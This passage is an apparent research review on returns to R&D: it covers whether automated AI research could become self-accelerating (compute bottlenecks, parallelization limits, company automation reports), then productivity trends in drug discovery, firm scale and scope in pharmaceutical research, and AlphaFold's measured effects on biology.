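| 2-fold | 4% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

At the higher r, the staff's own estimate would put the loop above the threshold, but the lower estimates would not. On this calibration, it is therefore unlikely but possible that the loop was self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

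### Automating only part of the work

AI can improve at research by learning to do more of the tasks or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. A single capability score combines the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models them separately and finds that both have to improve quickly for AI research to speed itself up. If AI only gets more efficient, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits how fast research can go. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work.

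In this model, the tasks left to people limit how much research can be done, even with unlimited AI labour. Under Tadepalli's preferred assumption about how easily work on one task can replace work on another, automating half the tasks allows at most 6 times as much research as people could do alone, and automating 90 percent allows at most about 370 times as much.

Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and acceleration requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Converting this time horizon into the share of research tasks that AI can complete requires an assumption about how many very long tasks research contains.

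In simulations that draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency affects the result most. Acceleration is self-sustaining in none of the draws where that rate is in the slowest fifth, compared with 85 percent of those where it is in the fastest fifth.

This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is still too weak, because they ask whether AI already adds enough to research, while Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would eventually follow if both kinds of improvement kept their recent relationship to research effort. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure does not account for a shortage of it.

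Acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of model development where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If a program uses only half a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. And if two necessary processes cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. AI could therefore cause a spurt in algorithmic progress that ends when only work it cannot speed up remains. Progress could also stay limited to skills like optimizing code and do little for the wider economy.

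### Computing power for experiments

Adding AI researchers helps less if they all need the same chips to test their ideas. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, called σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing better experiments to run. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which is implausible.

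Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The large rise gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour can readily replace computing power.

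They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

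Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of R&D computing and final training runs took 10 percent. Because Whitfill and Wu's ratio is fixed, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in the data, so the second estimate compares two inputs when only one of them varies.

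Whitfill and Wu report that their conclusions hold in every check they tried. But when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), slightly below 1 and in the range where computing power limits progress.

It would help to know how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that further research could improve these extrapolations. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-time improvement would speed up research without removing the limit. To remove it, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

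### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against treating a better algorithm and a larger training run as interchangeable, as Cunningham and colleagues' calibration does. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested had made the model about 8 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total gain to less than 100-fold. Ho and colleagues, using models of all sizes, estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

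Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of this gap to two changes whose gains grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Extrapolating to the computing power used to train a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations together. These two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

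If this is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from using known algorithms with more computing power. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4-fold a year, so developers kept gaining more from the transformer without inventing anything new. Those gains would stop if computing power stopped growing, and an r estimated from past data would be too high for an AI system that improves itself on a fixed supply of chips. In very small training runs, algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law.

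The experiments support this less firmly than Cunningham and colleagues suggest in calling the evidence conclusive. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a small error in estimating how the transformer's advantage grows with scale becomes a large one when extrapolated to the size of a leading model. Ho and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), finding a negligible change when their statistical model allowed the benefit of scale to vary over time. But they relied on published results from many different models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared designs under the same conditions.

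Even if past gains did depend on scale, future ones might not. Companies that expected to have more chips every year had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues argue that with a fixed supply of chips, researchers or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. No one knows how much progress this would bring.

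### How many researchers can work at once

Full automation would increase research effort far more than it grew in the data used to estimate λ. For example, testing of the chess engine Stockfish grew about 10-fold over the period covered. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that we cannot assume λ stays constant over very large increases in research effort. If λ were constant, enough researchers could produce any pace of progress. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, about 50 million times the effort would make the engine improve 1,000 times as fast. But no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because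 they have to design, install and test changes in sequence.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. For example, a good simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at the same time.

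Progress after automation depends on how fast these tools improve. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition still applies. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips, though an r below 1 still rules it out.

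AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share results instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to think alike, so many may pursue the same idea. Some steps also have to happen in sequence, however many copies there are. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

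There is little evidence on where the ceiling lies. METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and METR varied total spending, not the number of agents working at once. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would test his argument more directly.

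### How fast and how large an acceleration could be

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much AI progress could speed up if AI fully automated AI research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They give a probability of about 60 percent that at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, would happen within one year, and about 20 percent that ten years of progress would.

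These probabilities come from simulations with four uncertain inputs:

- Automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The value of r, adjusted for fixed computing power, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by about 11 to 52 percent.
- Software can improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before it reaches its limits.

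All four estimates depend heavily on judgement, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They estimate the immediate speed-up from a survey of five researchers, several rough calculations and a simple economic model. They estimate the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better than the brain an ideal learner could be.

Their median r of 1.2 starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4, which they adjust for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. One adjustment doubles the estimate, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. The doubling is a compromise between two kinds of evidence, one suggesting a factor of 1.7 and the other 2.5. Using 1.7, with no other change, would reduce the median r to about 1.0, the point where progress no longer accelerates.

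The headline probabilities depend even more on how much full automation would speed up research at first, and less on whether progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve 6 times as fast as before. Under their assumptions, there is a 60 percent chance that automation alone would speed up software progress by more than that. Ten years of progress in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the chance that automation alone would exceed that is 17 percent. Both figures are almost the same as the headline probabilities.

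Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate. If AI did all the research, r stayed at its estimated level and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise 10-fold within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out obstacles such as shortages of computing power and limits on parallel work.

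In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave an 8 percent chance. These estimates are lower than Davidson and Houlden's partly because full automation, which Davidson and Houlden assume, might not arrive by then.

### What AI companies report

Companies report that AI does a quickly growing share of their research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate that work, so the 26 percent figure and the rise it represents need independent checking.

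Neither figure measures u, which is how strongly total research effort responds to capability. Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research doesn't necessarily advance 8 times as fast as a result. If the 26 percent were the share of tasks that AI can do by itself, then in Tadepalli's model the total gain in research would be at most a little over twofold, however much AI labour was available. This comparison is rough because AI also helps with work that people lead.

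Cunningham and colleagues report a test comparing the quality of decisions that AI and human researchers made about AI research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days.

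It is less clear that overall progress has sped up. METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months, with the faster rate in recent years. But companies also added staff and chips over this period, so the trend does not show how much AI's own research contributed. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their conclusion is not independent support for the calibration.

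Steady progress would not prove that the loop is below the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone can see an acceleration. For example, if the strength of the loop is 1.1, β is 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency is growing 3-fold a year, the growth rate would take about nine years to double. The paper also points out that progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop.

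Companies could learn more by measuring u directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials to measure how much researchers' productivity rises when AI becomes more capable. For example, a company could give some teams a new model while others keep the previous one, then compare how much each group improves the same software.

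## Returns to research in drug discovery and biotechnology

Drug research has a longer record than AI research, and its output is easier to count because regulators approve every new medicine. The cost of each new drug has risen greatly since 1950. Yet large companies seem to get more from some kinds of research than small ones do, so a firm may gain from growing even when returns across the field are poor.

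### New drugs per research dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry R&D fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, reviews this decline in an essay for the OECD. In 2012, he and three co-authors named the trend Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's Law.

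Eroom's law doesn't give a value for r, because both duplicated effort and growing difficulty lower the number of drugs per dollar. Suppose that annual approvals had stayed level while spending rose a hundredfold. With a λ of 0.5, the extra spending should have produced ten times as many drugs a year if discovery had become no harder. Duplication would then account for a tenfold fall in drugs per dollar, and growing difficulty for a further tenfold fall. With a λ of 1, growing difficulty would account for the whole hundredfold fall. Part of the actual fall also reflects scientists' pay, which has risen faster than prices.

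The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones, many of them now cheap generics. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety failure and seldom relax a requirement. Companies habitually added staff and money to projects. They also relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which proved a poor guide to what helps patients.

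Only the first of these is clearly a case of ideas getting harder to find. Stricter rules raise the cost of an approval even if the science is no harder, and a government could relax them. Any β calculated from approvals therefore reflects both the difficulty of the biology and the regulator's policy.

The decline in the number of new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved 21 novel drugs that year and has approved roughly 45 to 60 in most years since 2017, including 50 in 2024. Spending grew too, so drugs per dollar rose by less than approvals did. Even doubling drugs per dollar would reverse only one of the six or seven halvings since 1950. Many of the recent drugs treat rare diseases, so they can be tested in smaller trials but help fewer patients.

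The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in a 2025 review of 20 of the largest drug companies that their average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $2.12 billion in 2023 to $2.23 billion in 2024.

### Medicines, years of life and crop yields

Bloom and colleagues corrected for rising pay as they did for chips, and found that new drugs per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s. The number had fallen about elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered.

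If λ is 1 and every drug adds the same amount to medicine, this fall implies that β is above 1 and r is therefore below 1. However, counting drugs gives a minor variation on an old pill the same weight as the first cure for a disease.

Bloom and his co-authors therefore also measured the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell, and compared these with the number of medical publications and clinical trials on each disease. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. Research productivity had risen for about a decade before that decline, so research in a field can become easier for a while. Years of life saved is also an imperfect measure of research output, because people live longer when they stop smoking.

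For agriculture, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses harvests per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Corn yields grew at a fairly steady rate of under 2 percent a year, while research to improve corn seed grew more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009. This gives a β of about 7, or about 4.5 if research on pesticides and herbicides is included. These values imply that r for corn is only about 0.14 to 0.22. Cotton is an exception, since its research productivity rose slightly on the broader measure of research effort.

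The r for corn is far below that for chips, partly because progress in the two is measured in different units. Corn is measured by yield per acre, which is limited by how much sunlight a plant can turn into grain and is closer to what people value than the transistor count used for chips.

### Size and breadth in drug discovery

Field-wide data do not show what a single company would gain from doing more research. The best-known study of this question, *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996), uses internal records from ten large drug companies. According to *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003), these companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, and the records cover up to 30 years.

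Henderson and Cockburn looked at individual research programmes, such as a company's work on depression, and counted the important patents each produced. They estimated how this count varied with the programme's own budget, the company's total research spending and the breadth of its research. They measured breadth by the number of programmes on which a company spent at least $500,000 a year on average. They also used a concentration index, the sum of the squared budget shares, which is 0.5 for a company with two equal programmes and 0.1 for one with ten.

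They concluded that larger research efforts are more productive, partly because of economies of scale and partly because of economies of scope, which are the gains from doing different kinds of research in the same organization. A company with many programmes can use a finding from one in another and make better use of rivals' discoveries.

It is uncertain how much of the advantage comes from breadth and how much from size. An earlier draft of the study, Henderson and Cockburn (1993), reported no increasing returns to scale for either the company or the programme, but did find benefits from sharing fixed costs, from breadth and from absorbing other people's knowledge. Danzon and her co-authors say the published study found returns to scale for the company but not for the programme, whereas Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2007), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, say it found them for both.

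The two effects are hard to separate with only ten companies, because those that spend more usually run more programmes. Danzon and colleagues also note that most of the variation in the data comes from changes within each company over time, and that most companies grew while research technology was changing. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from better technology. The evidence that breadth helps is more consistent than the evidence that a bigger budget for one programme brings a more than proportional gain.

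Other studies of discovery also disagree about economies of scale. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Vernon and Grabowski, 1995) found that larger firms spent less per approved drug, with the strongest signs of economies of scale in discovery and animal testing. *The Nature and the Extent of the Market* (2004) reports no advantage of scale in discovery, measured by a compound's chance of eventual success. Both findings can be right if large firms find and test compounds more cheaply but are no better at choosing them.

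### Size and experience in clinical trials

Clinical trials are a different kind of work from discovery. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety, usually in healthy people. Phase 2 tests whether it works in a small group of patients, and phase 3 tests it in a large one. A company that runs many trials learns how to design them and deal with doctors and regulators.

Cockburn and Henderson (2001), in *Scale and scope in drug development*, followed the same ten companies into human trials and counted a drug as a success if it led to an application for FDA approval. According to Danzon and her co-authors, Cockburn and Henderson found that breadth helped, as did experience with similar diseases, but total spending on development did not.

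However, the effect of breadth became statistically insignificant once the analysis controlled for fixed differences between companies. If the broad companies were better managed throughout the period, for example, the first estimate of breadth's effect would have included the effect of good management. The second estimate excludes such fixed differences, but it can detect an effect only when a company's breadth changes over time.

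Danzon and her co-authors used a much larger sample of over 1,900 compounds from more than 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. They measured experience by the number of compounds a firm had worked on. Experience made little difference in phase 1 but considerably raised the chance of success in later phases. The benefit diminished as experience grew, and they found no sign that scale helped beyond a threshold.

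In phase 2 trials, firms that concentrated on a few areas did somewhat better than broad ones, the opposite of what the ten-company study first suggested. Drugs from small firms were also more likely to succeed if a large firm became a partner, so a small firm can get some of the benefits of scale without growing.

Success rates are a poor measure of research ability because companies choose which drugs to test. In a model by Arora and his co-authors, a company starts trials if the chance of success multiplied by the expected revenue is greater than the cost of the trials. If trials cost $100 million and a successful drug would bring in $1 billion, any compound with more than a 10 percent chance is worth testing. A company with a better sales force might expect $2 billion and test any compound with more than a 5 percent chance. It would then fail more often than its rival even if its scientists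 were equally good.

Arora and colleagues estimated this choice together with the chance of success, using over 3,000 projects that began between 1980 and 1994. Established drug companies still did better than new biotechnology firms after allowing for the scale and breadth of their research. Older biotechnology firms resembled the established companies more closely. This suggests that firms learn to develop drugs as they age, although the weaker biotechnology firms may have closed earlier.

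Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* found evidence of the same selection problem in 235 cancer drug candidates. Firms that had not yet developed a successful drug moved more of their candidates from phase 1 to phase 2 than mature firms did, but those candidates had weaker phase 2 results and were less likely to reach phase 3 or win approval. A start-up with one or two compounds has good reason to keep developing a weak one, since stopping may mean closing the company.

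The advantage of size seems to disappear among the largest companies. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development compared drugs that entered trials between 1993 and 2004 in *Approval success rates higher for smaller firms among top 50 pharmaceutical companies*. Drugs from the smaller companies in the top 50 were approved more often, which fits the threshold that Danzon and her co-authors found. These companies may also have succeeded more often because they were choosier about what to test.

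### How increasing and decreasing returns can coexist

Samuel Graves and Nan Langowitz found in 1993 that drug companies with larger research budgets discovered more new drugs, but the increase was less than proportional to their spending. In *Research-and-Development Productivity* (1996), they compared 117 companies from many industries in the United States, Europe and Japan. They found that patents rose less than proportionally to R&D spending in every industry and region, even when they gave more weight to influential patents.

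These results can be reconciled with the finding that larger research efforts are more productive. *Innovation, R&D productivity, and global market share in the pharmaceutical industry* reports both patterns in the same sample of drug companies from 1987 to 1989. R&D spending had diminishing returns, but larger firms got more from both the average research dollar and an additional one. A firm's size, which includes its sales and manufacturing, can make its research more productive even if each addition to the research budget achieves less than the last.

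A hypothetical company shows how the distinction between budgets and breadth can produce a similar pattern. Suppose that the number of patents from each research programme depends on three things:

patents per programme = k × (programme budget)^0.5 × (company research budget)^0.3 × (number of programmes)^0.2

If the company doubles the budget of every programme, its patents rise by a factor of 2^0.8, or 74 percent. Returns are decreasing, because spending has risen by 100 percent. If it instead doubles the number of programmes and leaves each budget unchanged, spending also doubles, but each programme produces 2^0.5 times as many patents as before, or 41 percent more. With twice as many programmes, the company's total patents rise by a factor of 2.8, so returns are increasing.

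These numbers depend on the chosen exponents, and no study has established the true values. The example also assumes that the new programmes are as promising as the old ones. If the company has already chosen the best diseases to work on, the gain from adding more will be smaller. A study that compares companies by total spending alone does not separate larger spending on each programme from spending on additional programmes, so its result will depend on which kind of growth was more common in its sample.

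Studies also differ in whether they count patents or approved drugs. Patents come early and cost little compared with trials, while approvals come a decade or more later. A company could have increasing returns in patents and decreasing returns in approved drugs if its extra patents led mostly to compounds that failed in patients.

### Why cheap tools did not make drugs cheap

The tools of biological research have improved far faster than its medical results. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a human genome at nearly $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost therefore halved about every 14 months, faster than Moore's Law. Commercial prices for synthetic genes fell less steeply, from several dollars per DNA letter in the early 2000s to around ten cents by the late 2010s.

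Such tools make up only part of the cost of a drug. Danzon and her co-authors cite an estimate that each new drug reaching the market around 2000 cost $802 million, including the cost of failures and the interest on money tied up for years. Research before human trials accounted for about two fifths of this. Even if that research had been free, each drug would still have cost almost $500 million.

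A higher success rate would have saved more money. For each approved drug, about 250 compounds entered preclinical testing and roughly five entered human trials. If two of those five had succeeded instead of one, the cost per approved drug would have roughly halved, because the same research and trials would have produced twice as many drugs.

Cheaper tools raise the share of drug candidates that work only if they help researchers choose better molecules. Suppose that one molecule in a thousand would work in patients, and that a laboratory test passes 90 percent of these but also 1 percent of the others. Of a million molecules, about 10,900 would pass, but only 900 of them, or 8 percent, would work. Testing ten times as many molecules would produce ten times as many candidates, but still only 8 percent would work. If the test wrongly passed half as many bad molecules, the share would rise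 to 15 percent.

The most important choice is usually the target, the molecule in the body that a drug is meant to affect. A drug can do what its designers intended and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. Sequencing can help by showing which genetic differences go with which illnesses. But a link between a gene and a disease may not show whether changing that gene's activity in an adult would help, so researchers still have to test the drug in people.

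Human trials are slow, and better laboratory equipment does little to speed them up, because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they get better. Regulators also need enough evidence to detect uncommon side effects, which may require thousands of patients. According to Danzon and her co-authors, a drug took 12 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval.

Competition with good existing drugs also makes trials larger. When earlier drugs have already achieved much of the possible improvement, a new drug tends to offer a smaller gain over them. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that offers half as large a gain needs about four times as many patients. Past success therefore makes further progress more expensive, and cheaper sequencing does not reduce this added cost.

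### Returns to public research money

Governments pay for much of the early research that drug companies use. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied how this funding affects private invention. They traced links from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, through scientific publications, to patents held by drug and biotechnology firms.

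The study found that an additional $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 private-sector patents, or one for every $3.7 million. Simply comparing patents across research areas with different funding would be misleading, because the NIH may give more money to areas where discoveries are already likely. The study therefore used differences in funding that came from the NIH's rules. Committees rank grant applications, and each NIH institute funds its own in order of rank until its money runs out, so two equally promising areas can receive different amounts.

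This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the firm studies. But it measures the gain from adding money to existing budgets, and the gain might be smaller if the whole budget doubled. It therefore estimates neither λ nor r. Many patents also never lead to a medicine.

A funder also has to decide whether to concentrate its money in a few centres. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 60 studies. Among those of universities and research institutes, more found that productivity per unit of cost rose with size than found that it fell. Some found that it rose up to a point and then fell. There were fewer studies of individual laboratories and projects, and their results were mixed.

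Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues did not grade the studies by quality, because the methods differed too much to compare. Counting the positive results could therefore be misleading. Good researchers also tend to move to large, well-known institutes, so these may be more productive because of whom they attract rather than because of their size. The review recommends deciding case by case instead of favouring either large or small centres in general.

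### Where returns diminish and where they may increase

The evidence for diminishing returns is strongest for established products and for spending on a single line of research. Corn breeding is the clearest case, with an r far below 1. New medicines probably also have an r below 1, although regulatory requirements and the choice of output measure make that estimate less reliable. The recovery since 2010 is too small and too recent to change that conclusion.

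Increasing returns are most plausible when a small organization adds new lines of research that can share equipment and knowledge, or gains its first experience of large trials. The evidence for both comes mainly from data that end by 2005, before cheap sequencing. Contract research companies and partnerships may have since made these advantages easier to buy. There is little evidence that the largest companies get increasing returns in trials.

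Research tools may also have high returns, but falling prices alone are not enough to show this. The research behind cheaper sequencing, like that behind cheaper artificial light, is spread over many fields, including chips, optics and chemistry.

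## How much AI speeds up biological research

Like cheap sequencing, AI came from outside biology and has improved some steps of research far more than others. Its effect on biology is a cross-field spillover, in which progress in one field raises the technology level of another. The best evidence comes from AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind made it freely available in 2021, and public databases record much of biologists' work since then.

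### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that a laboratory pays for from a fixed budget. In this model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research as a whole. (Charles Jones, who introduced the ideas production function, is a different economist.)

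Suppose that some tasks take up a share x of the budget, and AI makes them nearly free. In Jones's model, the pace of progress per dollar rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − x)^k

The exponent k is 1 if research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. It is higher if more work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median field had a value equivalent to a k of about 2. That study relied on differences between people, so its result may not apply to AI.

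A hypothetical drug programme spends half its budget on laboratory research and half on human trials. AI then makes the laboratory research nearly free. If k is 1, the company can run twice as many programmes for the same money, so progress doubles. If k is 2, progress quadruples, because the extra laboratory work also replaces some trials, for example by weeding out molecules that would have failed. If AI instead cut the cost of laboratory research to a tenth, the fourfold gain would shrink to 2.3-fold.

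| Share of the budget that AI makes nearly free | Gain with fixed proportions (k = 1) | Gain in the median field (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The 40 percent row is probably the most relevant to real drugs, since research before human trials made up about 40 percent of the cost in the estimate that Danzon et al. cite.

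The formula leaves out delays. If the hypothetical programme spends six years in the laboratory and six in trials, and the trials take as long as before, the first drug to benefit arrives after six years instead of twelve. Until then, approvals continue at the old rate because they come from candidates already in trials. After that, the company gets more drugs only if it can run more trials or put better candidates into them. If patients are scarce and the candidates are no better, it gets the same number of drugs at half the cost.

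Research also gets harder as medicine advances, which reduces the gain. With a β of 2, a permanent fourfold rise in research productivity would eventually make medicine only twice as advanced as it would otherwise be.

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. With a k of 2, he calculates that AI, however capable, would have to take over about half of the research tasks people now do to make progress ten times as fast. He gives AlphaFold as an example, since it vastly improved one step without speeding up drug design much.

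### What AlphaFold changed

A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists have determined the shapes of only about 130,000 different proteins by experiment since the 1970s. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the protein's sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment, and its public database holds over 200 million predictions.

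*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the number of new protein structures determined by experiment has stayed almost the same since AlphaFold2's release. One reason is that AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while drug researchers may need to know how the shape changes when another molecule binds to it. Biologists also use the predictions to make experiments easier. A common way to interpret X-ray data is to start from a similar structure, which used to require a closely related protein whose structure was already known. By the end of the study, more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without such a relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

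Hill and Stein measured how predicted structures affected later research by following about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. Papers on the other proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on this group, and the gap reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

This is a relative change, and some of it could have come from research shifting away from solved proteins. Even if none did, the average estimate implies that the total number of papers rose by only about a tenth. The increase is small because solved proteins, though few, had each attracted at least nine times as many papers as an unsolved one.

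Early drug research did not show the same shift. Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether a candidate drug acts on a given protein, and found no significant rise for previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of these experiments secret. A shortage of possible targets probably doesn't explain the result, since approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of the roughly 4,500 proteins that drugs might be able to affect. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first have to learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease. If so, drug research may follow.

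In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found larger effects among researchers who built on AlphaFold2. These researchers submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than other structural biologists but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, though the researchers saw no such increase in clinical citations across their own work. The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, but ambitious laboratories may still have adopted the tool sooner, so the results do not prove that AlphaFold2 caused these differences.

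AlphaFold2 could greatly increase the number of structures its users produce while barely raising the total. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) linked 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If the teams behind those structures produced 45 percent more than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7 percent higher. A rise that small would be easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

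These studies measure one program's effect over three or four years, mostly on structures and papers. None of them estimates s, the long-run percentage gain in biology from a 1 percent gain in AI.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Clinical trials measure medical progress more directly. Boston Consulting Group analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human testing. According to ProMarket, their success rate in phase 1 was 80 to 90 percent, compared with a historical norm of about half. In phase 2 it was about 40 percent, which is typical for the industry.

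IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, found a similar pattern at small drug companies. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland 2026) reports that their AI-enabled programmes had a phase 1 success rate of 75 percent over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Both this sample and Boston Consulting Group's are small. Across the industry, success rates did not change, and development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

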